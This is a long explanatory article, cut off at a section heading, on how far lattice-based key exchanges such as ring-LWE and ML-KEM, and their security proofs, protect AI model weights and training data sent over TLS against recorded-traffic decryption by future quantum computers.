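# Can a Lattice-Based Key Exchange Protect AI Model Weights and Training Data in Transit? What the Security Proof Covers

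## Recorded traffic, encryption keys and lattice problems

An AI developer that trains a model in one data centre and runs it in another has to copy the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, over a network link. The copy is encrypted, but someone with a tap on the cable can record the traffic and keep it. They can't read the recording at first, but they could decrypt it later if they got hold of a machine that can work out the encryption key, most likely a large quantum computer.

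Recorded traffic is encrypted data that someone copies in transit and stores in the hope of decrypting it later, a tactic security engineers call "harvest now, decrypt later". One defence is a lattice-based key exchange. In a key exchange, two machines open a connection by agreeing on a secret key over a public line. In the lattice-based kind, the key depends on a mathematical problem that its designers knew no fast quantum method for solving. *Post-quantum key exchange for the TLS protocol* (Bos, Costello and colleagues, 2015; first published in 2014) presented one for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard for ML-KEM, a scheme from the same family. These schemes come with a proof, under stated conditions, that anyone who can break them can also solve a well-studied problem about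 lattices.

### How TLS protects a file

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version of the protocol. Suppose the sending machine opens the connection as the client. It picks a fresh secret number, computes a public "key share" from it, and sends the share in an opening message called the ClientHello, along with a list of the ciphers it supports. The receiving machine, the server, picks its own secret and replies with a ServerHello containing its key share and its choice of cipher. Each side then combines its own secret with the other's key share to get the same value. An eavesdropper sees both shares but neither secret. In the classical method, elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, recovering a secret from its share requires solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for ordinary computers at the usual key sizes.

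So far neither machine has verified the other's identity. An attacker in the middle could run one key exchange with the client and another with the server, and read everything they send. The server therefore sends a certificate, which ties its name to a long-term public key, and a signature over all the messages so far, which only the holder of the matching private key can produce. A final keyed checksum confirms that both sides have the same record of the exchange. The certificate, signature and checksum are encrypted; only the ClientHello and the ServerHello are sent unencrypted.

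TLS then cuts the file into records of at most 16 kilobytes and encrypts each with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key on both sides. The cipher is usually AES, with a key of 128 or 256 bits. A 225-gigabyte set of weights makes nearly 14 million records, and the security of every one depends on the secret from the opening exchange.

### What Shor's algorithm breaks

In the 1990s Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that computes discrete logarithms and factors large numbers efficiently. Someone who has recorded the traffic could run it on a stored elliptic-curve key share to find the secret behind it, then repeat the receiver's calculations to get the file's keys. Longer keys are not a practical remedy. Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* that RSA, the older method based on factoring, would need keys of many gigabytes to resist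 this attack.

The same algorithm breaks signatures, but an attacker who recovers a server's signing key can only impersonate that server from then on, and can't use the key against connections that ended years before. Bos and colleagues kept ordinary signatures in their design and replaced only the key exchange, because authentication has to hold only when the connection is made, while confidentiality has to last as long as the data matters. Banerjee and colleagues add exceptions, such as signatures on firmware that stays in use for decades.

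Quantum computers threaten AES far less than they threaten elliptic-curve cryptography. The best general quantum attack on AES is Grover's algorithm, which searches N possible keys in roughly √N steps. For a 128-bit key that means about 2^64 steps, which must run one after another. Splitting the search among 65,536 quantum computers makes it only 256 times faster. Valsorda's *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* estimates that, even with fast machines running for ten years without a fault, the attack would need about 140 trillion quantum processors, each with 724 logical (error-corrected) qubits. For comparison, it uses an estimate that one machine running Shor's algorithm could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes.

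The common rule of thumb that AES keys must double in length to stay safe is a misconception, according to Valsorda, and Banerjee and colleagues agree that AES-128 remains secure in practice. The question hardly matters for a developer, since TLS already offers 256-bit AES keys. The weak point of recorded traffic is the exchange that produced the key.

### Forward secrecy, and what it leaves open

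TLS 1.3 offers forward secrecy, which keeps recorded sessions secret even if a long-term key leaks later. According to Rescorla, this holds only if both machines have erased the session key and everything from which it could be recreated. Older connections often lacked forward secrecy. In one mode of TLS 1.2, the client encrypted its secret to the server's long-term RSA key, so anyone who stole that key could decrypt every recorded session that had used it.

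A quantum attacker does not need the long-term key to decrypt recorded traffic. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, tested the attack on TLS 1.3 with the quantum step simulated. They changed the encryption software to log the one-time secret that a quantum computer would recover from the key share. A separate program then rebuilt all the traffic keys exactly from that secret and the captured packets. Forward secrecy only made the attacker break each session separately.

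The damage from breaking a key exchange depends on how much data the session carries. TLS 1.3 can refresh its keys during a long transfer, but it derives each new key from the previous one and adds no fresh randomness, so one break of the opening exchange exposes the whole transfer, even a terabyte of weights. SSH, the protocol that administrators use to reach remote machines, can run a new key exchange midway. In one test by Blanco-Romero and colleagues, an attacker would have needed 37 separate breaks to read a five-megabyte SSH transfer with frequent key exchanges, which added about 2 per cent to the traffic.

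### What AI developers send, and how large it is

Weights move more often than the opening example suggests. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, one group of processors updates the weights while another runs the model to generate new attempts, and the second group needs every update. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ByteDance's production system for this traffic, which sends up to several terabytes of weights at intervals of a few minutes to a few tens of minutes. The weights go to as many as thousands of processors, some of them in other data centres. Inside a single cluster, *fabric-lib* (2025) reports a time of 1.3 seconds for sending a trillion-parameter model from 256 training processors to 128 that run it.

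This repetition weakens forward secrecy for weights. An eavesdropper who records a hundred updates, each sent in a separate session, needs to break only one late session to get a complete model. Splitting the weights over many direct connections, as *fabric-lib* does, would have the opposite effect if each connection had its own key exchange, because the eavesdropper would have to break many of them to assemble one copy.

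A checkpoint, a saved state from which training can resume, is larger than the weights alone because it also includes the optimiser's running statistics. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of training on the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the full checkpoint is 923 gigabytes and the weights alone are about 225. That system keeps the full checkpoint on the training machine's own disk, so losing the machine means losing the checkpoint, and a developer who wants a safe copy elsewhere has to send it over a network. For the largest language models, *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) lists more than 10 terabytes of training state. Developers also send training corpora from the places where they collect and clean them to the training cluster, and users send data with each request to a hosted model.

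Recorded traffic is inexpensive to store. TLS adds less than 1 per cent to the size of a large file once the recorder has stripped the network's packet headers. Blanco-Romero and colleagues use a cloud storage price of $12.16 per terabyte per year. At that price, a recorder pays roughly the following.

| What travels | Published size | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full training state of a large language model (*Green Distributed AI Training*) | over 10 TB | over $120 |
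| Full checkpoint, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (*FlashNext-RL*) | 923 GB | $11 |
| Weights for serving, same model (*FlashNext-RL*) | about 225 GB | $2.70 |
| A model's working memory while it answers, the "KV cache" (*Green Distributed AI Training*) | 1–10 GB | 1–12 cents |
| Text of a request, as tokens (*Green Distributed AI Training*) | 10–100 KB | far below a cent |

Tape is cheaper still, at $5.25 per terabyte for the medium. The figures exclude the cost of tapping the line, which Blanco-Romero and colleagues deliberately do not estimate. Tapping is surely harder than storage, but an adversary that has managed it has no financial reason to discard a recording of weights. To decrypt the recording later, it must also keep an exact copy of the connection's opening messages, a couple of kilobytes, because the file's keys depend on a hash of them.

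### Learning with errors

A lattice-based key exchange fills the same slot in TLS as the elliptic-curve one, with key shares of a different kind. Their secrecy comes from a problem called learning with errors, or LWE, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives a small example with four unknowns. All arithmetic is modulo 17: after each calculation one keeps only the remainder on division by 17, as on a clock with seventeen hours. Without errors, the first four equations would read:

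14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ = 7
13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ = 0
6s₁ + 10s₂ + 13s₃ + 1s₄ = 3
10s₁ + 4s₂ + 12s₃ + 16s₄ = 13

Anyone who remembers school algebra can solve these by subtracting multiples of one equation from another until the unknowns drop out. The answer is (0, 13, 9, 11). In Regev's version somebody has added a small error, here never more than one either way, to each right-hand side:

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8
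13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16
6s₁ + 10s₂ + 13s₃ + 1s₄ ≈ 3
10s₁ + 4s₂ + 12s₃ + 16s₄ ≈ 12

(The 16 is one less than 0 on the seventeen-hour clock.) Solving these equations as if they were exact gives (0, 9, 1, 2), which satisfies all four but is wrong in three of its four places. The mistake shows up only in further equations. Regev's fifth is 9s₁ + 5s₂ + 9s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 9. The true secret gives 8, which is off by one, while the false one gives 15. Elimination fails because multiplying and adding the equations also multiplies and adds their errors, until they obscure the answer.

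With four unknowns, a person can still find the secret by trying every possible pattern of errors. Each error is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 81 patterns. With 256 unknowns there are 3^256, a number with 123 digits. Better methods exist, and how well they work at real key sizes determines how much protection LWE gives. In general, an LWE problem is defined by a number of unknowns n, a modulus q and a rule for drawing small random errors. The attacker receives as many equations as it likes, each with random coefficients and a slightly wrong answer, and has to find the secret. Bos and colleagues give a realistic example of 640 equations in 256 unknowns modulo 4093, whose coefficients alone take up about 245 kilobytes. They instead used ring-LWE, a variant in which one row of coefficients determines the rest, which reduces the size to a few kilobytes.

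### Lattices and reductions

A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a few given vectors, called its basis. For example, (17, 13) and (24, 19) generate a lattice in the plane. Both vectors are long, but three times the first minus twice the second is (3, 1), the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice. The basis (3, 1) and (−2, 3) generates the same points and makes the short vectors easy to see. Finding such a basis from the original one is easy in two dimensions but becomes very hard in hundreds of dimensions.

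Cryptographers mostly use a relaxed version, the approximate shortest vector problem, which asks for a lattice vector at most a stated factor longer than the shortest one. In the small example, (−2, 3) would also be a solution with a factor of 2. The difficulty depends heavily on the factor. A classical algorithm from 1982 solves the problem efficiently when the factor may grow exponentially with the dimension, but for very small factors the problem is NP-hard, a class that computer scientists regard as intractable in general. Lattice cryptography uses factors between these extremes, which grow like a power of the dimension. The case for hardness there rests on the failure so far to find a fast algorithm, not on a proof.

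LWE can be restated as a lattice problem. Regev gives an example with seven equations in four unknowns, modulo 17. There are about 410 million possible lists of seven answers, but only 83,521 of them are free of error, one for each possible secret. These exact lists, repeated every 17 units in each direction, form a lattice in seven dimensions. The published answers contain small errors, so they form a point slightly off that lattice, and finding the secret means finding the nearest lattice point.

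The security argument needs a reduction, which is a proof that any method of solving problem B would also solve problem A, so B is at least as hard as A. Regev's survey gives a simple example. Suppose a program solves LWE for randomly chosen secrets but fails on one particular secret. One can choose a random vector t and add to the right-hand side of each equation the value that t would give there. With t = (1, 0, 0, 0), that value is 14 in the first equation, so the 8 becomes 22, which is 5 modulo 17. The errors stay the same, and the new secret is the old one plus t, which is random because t is. The program can solve the new equations, and subtracting t from its answer gives the original secret, so no secret is harder to find than a typical one.

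Such a result matters because a computer generates keys at random, so an attacker faces a typical instance of a problem rather than the hardest one. Li, Ng and Purcell (2022), in *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-Based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption*, contrast this with factoring, where some special instances are easy and nobody has proved that typical ones are hard. For LWE, Regev proved a much stronger reduction than the one above. He showed that a method for solving random LWE instances would also solve approximate lattice problems in the worst case, meaning for every lattice, including the most difficult. Random LWE is therefore hard if those problems are hard for even one family of lattices.

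The security proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. In 2010 Regev wrote that the best algorithms for these problems took exponential time and that quantum computers did not seem to help. That described the research at the time, and someone could find a better algorithm at any time. The reduction would still be correct, but the easier the lattice problems turn out to be, the less useful it is to a developer.

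### Three meanings of "verifiable"

Advocates of lattice-based encryption often call its security provable or verifiable, and these terms cover claims that different people have to check in different ways.

Anyone with the training can check a reduction line by line, but its conclusion is conditional. Bos and colleagues proved that their TLS connection is secure if its components are, and cited a proof that the lattice component is secure if a lattice problem is hard. Nobody can check the last condition this way, because there is no proof that any of these lattice problems is hard.

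Software is verifiable when someone shows, usually with a computer-checked proof, that the program does exactly what its specification prescribes. This rules out a class of errors that the mathematics of the key exchange doesn't cover. For example, Rescorla notes that a broken random number generator may let an attacker predict the secrets from values that TLS sends in the open. The attacker could then read the recorded traffic without a quantum computer, even though the key exchange is still sound on paper.

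An outsider can partly verify the settings of a TLS connection, because the ClientHello and ServerHello travel unencrypted and show which key exchange the two machines chose. A customer can test a public server this way in a few seconds. A private link between two data centres is harder to check, because the outsider needs either access to the line or the operator's word. The check doesn't show the quality of the software, and it doesn't work for transfers outside TLS. An eavesdropper on the line can also read these two messages to see which recordings are worth keeping.

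A developer could have any one of these without the others. For example, the proof could be sound but the server could fall back to elliptic curves, or the code could be verified but the scheme's lattice problem could later turn out to be easy. When a developer sends weights or data today over a connection with a lattice-based key exchange, what can the developer or an auditor check that gives reason to expect a recording to stay unreadable for as long as its contents matter?

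## How the ring-LWE key exchange works and what its protocol proof covers

Bos and colleagues modelled the ring-LWE key exchange on Diffie–Hellman, but the two machines compute with polynomials, each a list of n whole-number coefficients modulo q. The exchange is simple enough to carry out by hand with small numbers. Both machines start from the same public polynomial a, whose coefficients are random.

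1. The server picks two polynomials with small random coefficients, a secret s and an error e, and sends b = a·s + e.
2. The client picks its own small secret t and error f, and computes u = a·t + f.
3. The client also computes v = b·t + g, where g is one more small error. It sends u together with a hint about v, one bit for each coefficient.
4. The server computes w = u·s. Using the hint, it rounds w to the same string of bits that the client gets by rounding v.

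Expanding the formulas gives v = a·s·t + e·t + g and w = a·s·t + f·s. Both contain a·s·t, and their other terms are small, so v and w are nearly equal. An eavesdropper sees a, b, u and the hint. The obvious way to get the key from these is to find s or t, and finding s from a and b is the ring-LWE problem.

### A worked example

If n = 4 and q = 100, reducing a positive number means keeping its last two digits, and −41 becomes 59 by adding 100. Multiplying a polynomial by X shifts its list of coefficients one place to the right. The last coefficient moves to the front with its sign reversed, because X⁴ equals −1 in this arithmetic.

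Let the public polynomial a be (31, 78, 37, 58) and the server's secret s be (1, 1, 0, −1), which stands for 1 + X − X³. To get a·s, the server adds a to a copy of a shifted once, then subtracts a copy shifted three times:

(31, 78, 37, 58) + (−58, 31, 78, 37) − (−78, −37, −58, 31) = (51, 146, 173, 64)

Modulo 100 this is (51, 46, 73, 64). With the error e = (0, 1, −1, 1), the server sends b = (51, 47, 72, 65). Each entry of b gives an LWE equation like Regev's. The first is 31s₀ + 42s₁ + 63s₂ + 22s₃ ≈ 51. The four coefficients of a generate all four equations, whereas ordinary LWE would need sixteen numbers.

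The client's secret t is (1, 0, 1, −1) and its error f is (1, −1, 1, 0), which gives u = (73, 56, 27, 5). With g = (1, 0, −1, 0), the client gets v = (27, 54, 87, 61). The server multiplies u by s to get w = (24, 56, 88, 59). v and w differ by at most 3 in any position.

Both sides now need identical bits. The client counts a value from 25 to 74 as 1 and any other value as 0. If the server applied the same rule, it would get the wrong bit in the first position, where the client has 27 and the server has 24. To prevent this, the client sends a hint, which is 0 if its value lies in 0–24 or 50–74 and 1 if it lies in 25–49 or 75–99. The server then picks whichever of the hint's two ranges is nearer to its own value. In the first position the hint is 1, and 24 is one step from 25–49 but 25 steps from 75–99, so the server picks 25–49, which rounds to 1.

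| Place | Client's value | Client's bit | Hint | Server's value | Server's bit without hint | Server's bit with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 54 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 87 | 0 | 1 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 61 | 1 | 0 | 59 | 1 | 1 |

The hint is public, but it doesn't reveal the bit, because either value of the hint leaves two ranges of equal size, one that rounds to 0 and one that rounds to 1. The method works as long as the two sides' values differ by no more than 12, an eighth of the modulus. With every secret and error coefficient between −1 and 1, the difference can't exceed 9.

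This toy version protects nothing, because it has only 81 possible secrets and an eavesdropper can test each one by checking whether b − a·s contains only small numbers.

### The published parameters and what they cost

Bos and colleagues chose n = 1,024 and the modulus q = 2³² − 1. The secrets and errors come from a bell curve restricted to whole numbers, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so nearly every coefficient lies between −13 and 13. Because q is odd, its range does not divide evenly into quarters, which would slightly bias the rounded bits. The client removes this bias by doubling each value and adding −1, 0 or 1 at random before rounding.

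The modulus is so much larger than the errors that the two machines would end up with different keys only if at least one secret or error coefficient reached 512, about 160 standard deviations from zero. The probability of that is below 2^−131072. A smaller modulus would have made the messages shorter and the problem harder to break, and the designers conceded that the modulus could possibly be reduced.

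The paper targets 128-bit security, meaning an attack takes about 2^128 operations. It estimates that the best classical attack takes 2^163.8 operations. A quantum computer that reduced this number to its square root would need 2^81.9 operations, but the paper leaves open whether any quantum algorithm achieves the full speed-up on this problem.

The server's message is 4,096 bytes and the client's is 4,224, including 128 bytes of hints. With elliptic-curve signatures, the complete opening exchange grew by 8 KiB, from 1,278 bytes to 9,469. The speed tests used the OpenSSL encryption library with the scheme added, and the Apache web server on a two-core desktop computer. The abstract gives 506 connections a second for a 10 KiB page, 21 per cent fewer than with elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. The detailed results instead give 506 for a 1 KiB page, against 642 for the elliptic curve, and 495 against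 630 for a 10 KiB page. The loss in connections per second is a little over 21 per cent at both sizes. With RSA signatures, which take the server much longer to compute, the loss was 7.5 per cent at 1 KiB and 8.1 per cent at 10 KiB.

Those tests used many short connections, which is the worst case for a slower opening exchange. Copying 225 gigabytes of weights over one connection adds the 8 KiB only once, which is less than one part in 25 million of the transfer.

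### The assumption behind the proof

Bos and colleagues first proved the bare exchange secure against an eavesdropper, assuming that a problem called decision ring-LWE is hard. The problem is to tell two sources of data apart. One source picks a secret s once and then outputs pairs (a, a·s + e), with a new random a and a new error e each time. The other outputs pairs of unrelated random polynomials. Hard means that no feasible program does noticeably better than guessing.

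The proof changes the exchange in two stages. In the first, it replaces the server's message b with a random polynomial. An eavesdropper who behaved differently after this change could distinguish a ring-LWE pair from a random one, which the ring-LWE assumption rules out. Since b is now random, (a, u) and (b, v) are both ring-LWE pairs with the client's secret t. In the second stage, the proof replaces u and v with random polynomials, and the same argument applies. This stage needs the extra error g because without it, v would be an exact multiple of b and (b, v) would not be a ring-LWE pair.

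After the second stage, v is independent of everything sent between the two parties except the hint, and the hint leaves each key bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The eavesdropper can therefore only guess. Its advantage in the original exchange, meaning how much better it does than random guessing, is at most the sum of two ring-LWE advantages, which is a very small loss. A separate proof about worst-case lattice problems addresses the more difficult question of whether ring-LWE itself is hard.

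### The proof for the whole connection

For TLS as a whole, Bos and colleagues considered a stronger attacker than an eavesdropper who only listens. They used a model called authenticated and confidential channel establishment, which Jager and colleagues built in 2012. The attacker controls the network, so it can start connections and read, alter, delay, delete or invent messages. It can also obtain the session keys of connections other than its target.

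The attacker can win by making a client accept a connection in which the named server took no part, or by breaking the encrypted channel. To break the channel, the attacker can submit two messages of its choice, one of which a machine encrypts according to a hidden coin toss, and work out which one was encrypted. It can also break the channel by getting a machine to accept a forged or reordered record.

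To model forward secrecy, the proof lets the attacker take the two machines' long-term signing keys at any time after the machines have accepted the connection, but not before. The channel must remain secure even if the attacker does so.

The proof again proceeds by replacement:

1. Set aside connections in which the random values from the opening messages repeat, and those in which the attacker forged the server's signature. In every remaining case the client is talking to the real server.
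2. Guess in advance which connection the attacker will choose to attack.
3. In that connection, replace the bits that came out of the ring-LWE exchange with truly random ones.
4. Replace the master secret that TLS derives from those bits with a random one, and then do the same for the encryption keys.
5. The attacker now faces ordinary symmetric encryption under a random key, so winning means breaking the cipher.

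Adding up what an attacker could gain at each step gives a bound. With P machines and N connections in total, and ℓ random bits in each opening value, it is:

advantage ≤ N²/2^ℓ + P × (forging a signature) + N × (breaking the exchange + breaking two key derivations + breaking the cipher)

Each bracket is the best advantage any attacker has against that component. The factor N comes from the guess in step 2. N is about 2^30 for an operator with a billion connections, so the advantage against the exchange must still be small after it is multiplied by a billion.

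The proof covers the usual web arrangement, in which only the server proves its identity. This suits a client that uploads weights to a server, because the client learns who receives them. A server that sends out weights on request needs to know who is asking, which the basic theorem does not cover. The same security model can handle authentication on both sides with small changes to its definitions.

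The attacker in the model never sees the one-time secrets s and t, or anything else in a machine's working memory. If malware reads the secrets, or a faulty random number generator makes them predictable, the theorem no longer applies.

The proof also assumes the attacker uses an ordinary computer. Security proofs do not automatically hold against quantum attackers, partly because some of them rewind the attacker and run it again, which is problematic when the attacker is a quantum machine. Bos and colleagues noted that their proof runs the attacker once from start to finish, so Song's published conditions for extending such proofs to quantum attackers seem to apply. They did not work through the extension in detail.

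The proof also required moving the server's signature. In the Diffie–Hellman modes of TLS 1.2, the server signs early, and the signature covers only the opening random values and the server's key share. Proofs for those modes need a stronger assumption, that the exchange stays secure even if an attacker can submit a key share and see a value computed from the result. Ring-LWE doesn't meet that assumption in general, because an attacker allowed many such queries can extract the secret. In the new design, the server signs the whole conversation near the end of the opening exchange, as in TLS 1.3. Server authentication then depends on the signature alone. Signing the whole conversation also prevents an attacker from reusing a signature from one type of connection in another.

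### Ordinary signatures and later quantum computers

The first step of the proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, but only until the client accepts the connection. If a quantum computer recovers the signing key years later, an attacker who recorded the connection still has to solve ring-LWE to read it. This let Bos and colleagues keep the RSA and elliptic-curve certificates that commercial authorities were already issuing.

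An attacker who has the quantum computer while the connection is being made can impersonate the server. The attacker can compute the server's signing key ahead of time from its public certificate, then intercept the client's opening message, reply with its own ring-LWE share and sign the conversation with the stolen key. The client's checks all succeed. The attacker reads the weights as they arrive and can pass them on to the real server so that neither end notices. Ring-LWE gives no protection here because the attacker is the other party to the key exchange.

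*Post-quantum key exchange* (Alkim, Ducas and colleagues, 2017) presents NewHope, a successor to the 2014 design that also leaves authentication to existing signatures. The paper adds that keeping the two functions separate lets an engineer choose the best method for each, such as a lattice for the exchange and a hash function for the signature. Operators will still have to replace the existing signatures before there is a quantum computer able to forge them. This can take some planning on a private link between data centres, where one certificate may stay in service for years.

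### Fresh keys, erased secrets and resumed sessions

The theorem assumes that both machines draw new secrets for every connection, but server software has not always done this. According to Alkim and colleagues, Microsoft's SChannel library kept its "ephemeral" Diffie–Hellman keys for two hours to save time. With elliptic curves, reusing keys mostly just increases the damage if one leaks. With the 2014 exchange or the first version of NewHope, they warned that it would be "disastrous for security".

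A dishonest client can send the server a malformed share, chosen so that the outcome depends on a small part of the server's secret. If the server reuses that secret, the client can collect outcomes over many connections until it has the whole secret. *Cryptanalysis of ring-LWE based key exchange with key share reuse* (Fluhrer, 2016) showed that several ring-LWE exchanges are vulnerable to this attack, and concluded that they can't simply replace Diffie–Hellman in systems that keep a fixed key. *Leakage of Signal function with reused keys in RLWE key exchange* (Ding, Alsayigh and colleagues, 2016) described a related attack that recovers the secret from the hints in Ding's earlier protocol, and confirmed by experiment that it works.

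These attacks need no quantum computer. Suppose a server caches its key-exchange secret for two hours and receives a set of weights at noon while an eavesdropper records the traffic. If the eavesdropper can connect to the same server at one o'clock and extract the cached secret, they can decrypt the recording that same day. Alkim and colleagues pointed out that the caching usually happens in a higher layer of the TLS library than the key exchange, so an engineer who swaps in a new exchange may not notice it.

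Erasing secrets matters for the same reason, since anyone who later finds s on a disk or in a memory dump can repeat the server's calculation. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), which defines ML-KEM, requires fresh random bytes from an approved generator for every key and every encapsulation. It also requires software to destroy intermediate values before the algorithm ends. An implementer may keep the short seed that generates a private key but must guard it as closely as the key itself.

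A resumed session can lack forward secrecy even when every key exchange is secure. TLS 1.3 lets a returning client present a ticket for a secret from an earlier session, so the two machines don't have to check certificates again. If they derive the new keys from that secret alone, instead of combining it with a fresh key exchange, the resumed session has no forward secrecy. In both modes, data that the client sends with its first message, before the server replies, has no forward secrecy.

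A developer who pushes weight updates every few minutes has good reason to resume sessions, but doing so could help a quantum attacker. If the first session used an elliptic curve, an attacker who breaks that exchange gets the secret kept for resumption and can decrypt every later session that relied on that secret alone, without a new key exchange. A ticket is valid for at most seven days, but the server can issue new tickets in a resumed session, so the chain of resumed sessions may last longer.

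Many servers avoid storing old sessions by encrypting the leftover secret inside the ticket, under a key that only the server holds. Anyone who steals that key can decrypt recorded tickets, and then the recorded sessions that resumed from them without a fresh key exchange. In the older TLS 1.2, for which Bos and colleagues built their prototype, the ticket contains the original session's master secret and crosses the network before encryption begins, so the stolen key exposes the original session as well. An operator can avoid this by turning resumption off for bulk transfers, or by allowing only the mode with a fresh exchange. Either option adds a negligible amount of data compared with the size of the file.

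### How ML-KEM handles a reused key

ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism, in which one side generates a key pair and the other uses the public key to wrap a secret. Its designers added a re-encryption check that defeats malformed messages. *Improved attacks against key reuse in learning with errors key exchange* lists re-encryption as one of the two standard defences. The other combines several LWE values directly into the key.

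In the 2014 exchange the client picks its errors freely, so the server can't tell an honest share from a malicious one. In ML-KEM the sender picks a random 32-byte value m and hashes it together with a hash of the receiver's public key. The output determines both the shared key and all the randomness for encrypting m, including the small errors, so the sender can't choose them freely. The sender then encrypts m and transmits only the ciphertext.

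The receiver decrypts the ciphertext to get m, repeats the hashing, and encrypts m again with the resulting randomness. If the sender followed the rules, the new ciphertext exactly matches the one that arrived. If the two differ, the receiver outputs a different key, computed from the ciphertext and a secret random value stored with its private key, instead of reporting an error. The sender sees only a connection that failed for no stated reason, which gives no information about the secret. NIST forbids software from revealing the result of the comparison in any form.

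The exchange can also fail when both sides are honest, because the errors occasionally add up to too much. These failures depend on the secret, so an attacker who could cause enough of them might learn something about it. ML-KEM's settings keep failures extremely rare, with a probability of about 2^−139 per exchange for the smallest version and 2^−175 for the largest. Alkim and colleagues noted that NewHope would need both a transformation of this kind and a change to its errors before anyone could safely cache its keys.

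The check protects a reused key only against people who send invalid ciphertexts. Someone who steals the private key, or computes it from the public one, can still decrypt every session that relied on it. If a server keeps one ML-KEM key for a month, that person can decrypt the whole month's traffic. Forward secrecy still requires a new key for each connection.

### From the 2014 design to ML-KEM

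Jintai Ding described the protocol in 2012 with a slightly different hint, and Chris Peikert published a version in 2014. Alkim and colleagues credited the method to Peikert in an early version of their paper, but later corrected this because of Ding's earlier work. Bos and colleagues supplied real parameters, a proof of its security within TLS and working software.

NewHope kept n = 1,024 but cut the modulus to 12,289. It encodes each key bit in four coefficients, so it tolerates larger errors relative to the modulus, which make the underlying problem harder. It also replaced the bell curve with a simpler distribution that software can sample quickly without leaking information through its running time. An optimised version ran more than 27 times as fast as the 2014 code.

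NewHope's other main change, which matters most for recorded traffic, is to generate a new public polynomial a for each exchange from a 32-byte seed. The prototype of Bos and colleagues used one polynomial for every connection, generated once at random, though they advised that a standard should derive it from a hash function in a way anyone could check. Alkim and colleagues objected to a fixed polynomial for two reasons. Whoever chooses it could secretly build it from two small polynomials and use them to recover other people's secrets. Even an honestly chosen one would make every connection depend on a single lattice problem, so an organisation that could complete one enormous calculation, say a year of computing, could then read everybody's traffic, including old recordings. With a new polynomial for each exchange, an attacker must start again for each connection.

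NIST began its public competition for post-quantum standards in 2016 and received 82 submissions. *NewHope* (Alkim, Avanzi and colleagues, 2019), whose co-authors include Bos and Stebila, describes the NewHope entry, which has one version secure only against eavesdroppers and another that withstands active attacks. Bos and two of NewHope's designers also worked on a competing entry, Kyber, whose specification presents it as NewHope's successor. According to the abstract of *CRYSTALS*, the Kyber paper, Kyber's keys and ciphertexts are about half the size of NewHope's, and it is secure against active attackers.

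Kyber uses a different problem, module-LWE, in which the secret is a short list of small polynomials rather than one large one. In ML-KEM, each polynomial has 256 coefficients. Higher security levels use more polynomials (two, three or four), but the arithmetic stays the same.

| | 2014 exchange | NewHope, first version | ML-KEM-768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying problem | ring-LWE | ring-LWE | module-LWE |
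| Coefficients in the secret | 1,024 | 1,024 | 768 (3 × 256) |
| Modulus | 4,294,967,295 | 12,289 | 3,329 |
| Public polynomials | one for all connections | new for each exchange | new for each key |
| Bytes sent in both directions | 8,320 | 3,872 | 2,272 |
| Withstands active attacks on a reused key | no | no | yes |

NewHope did not reach the third round. NIST chose Kyber as one of four finalists for key establishment and kept FrodoKEM as an alternate. FrodoKEM descends from *Frodo* (Bos, Costello and colleagues, 2016), in which all four designers of the 2014 exchange joined others to drop the ring structure and return to plain LWE. NIST selected Kyber after the third round and derived ML-KEM from it, according to the Federal Register (2024) notice announcing the standard. NIST lists both Bos and Ding among Kyber's designers.

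TLS software today deploys ML-KEM, usually in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve key exchange. The 2014 exchange is a research prototype unsuitable for real traffic. Bos and colleagues mark the original code as deprecated on their project page and direct readers to a newer research library.

The 2014 theorem covers ring-LWE inside a modified TLS 1.2, so it doesn't apply to today's connections, which run ML-KEM inside TLS 1.3. The two security arguments have the same outline but different assumptions. Bos and colleagues avoided idealised hash functions in their TLS proof. ML-KEM's re-encryption check relies on hashing, and its proof treats the hash functions as perfectly random, which NIST describes as a heuristic model.

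Confidence in ring-LWE also does not transfer automatically to module-LWE. *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, a message to NIST's public mailing list during the competition, describes a reduction that comes close to showing that anyone who breaks Kyber's module-LWE problem can also break NewHope's ring-LWE problem. It falls short of a formal proof because an attacker on Kyber gets three or four noisy samples of the same secret, while an attacker on NewHope gets one. An auditor therefore has to examine the evidence for module-LWE separately.

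## The proof that ties ring-LWE to worst-case lattice problems

The proof for the TLS connection assumes that ring-LWE is hard. The main reason to accept that assumption is a theorem from 2010, which *On Ideal Lattices and Learning with Errors Over Rings* (Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev, 2013) proves in full. By this theorem, if no efficient quantum algorithm can find fairly short vectors in every ideal lattice (a lattice with extra symmetry), then no efficient attacker can tell ring-LWE samples from random data, even with a quantum computer.

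An if-then claim is equivalent to its contrapositive, which swaps the two halves and negates both. The contrapositive here is that if some attacker can tell ring-LWE samples from random data, a quantum computer can find fairly short vectors in every ideal lattice. Lyubashevsky and colleagues proved the theorem in this form by describing a quantum algorithm that uses the attacker's program as a subroutine to find these vectors.

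### Ideal lattices

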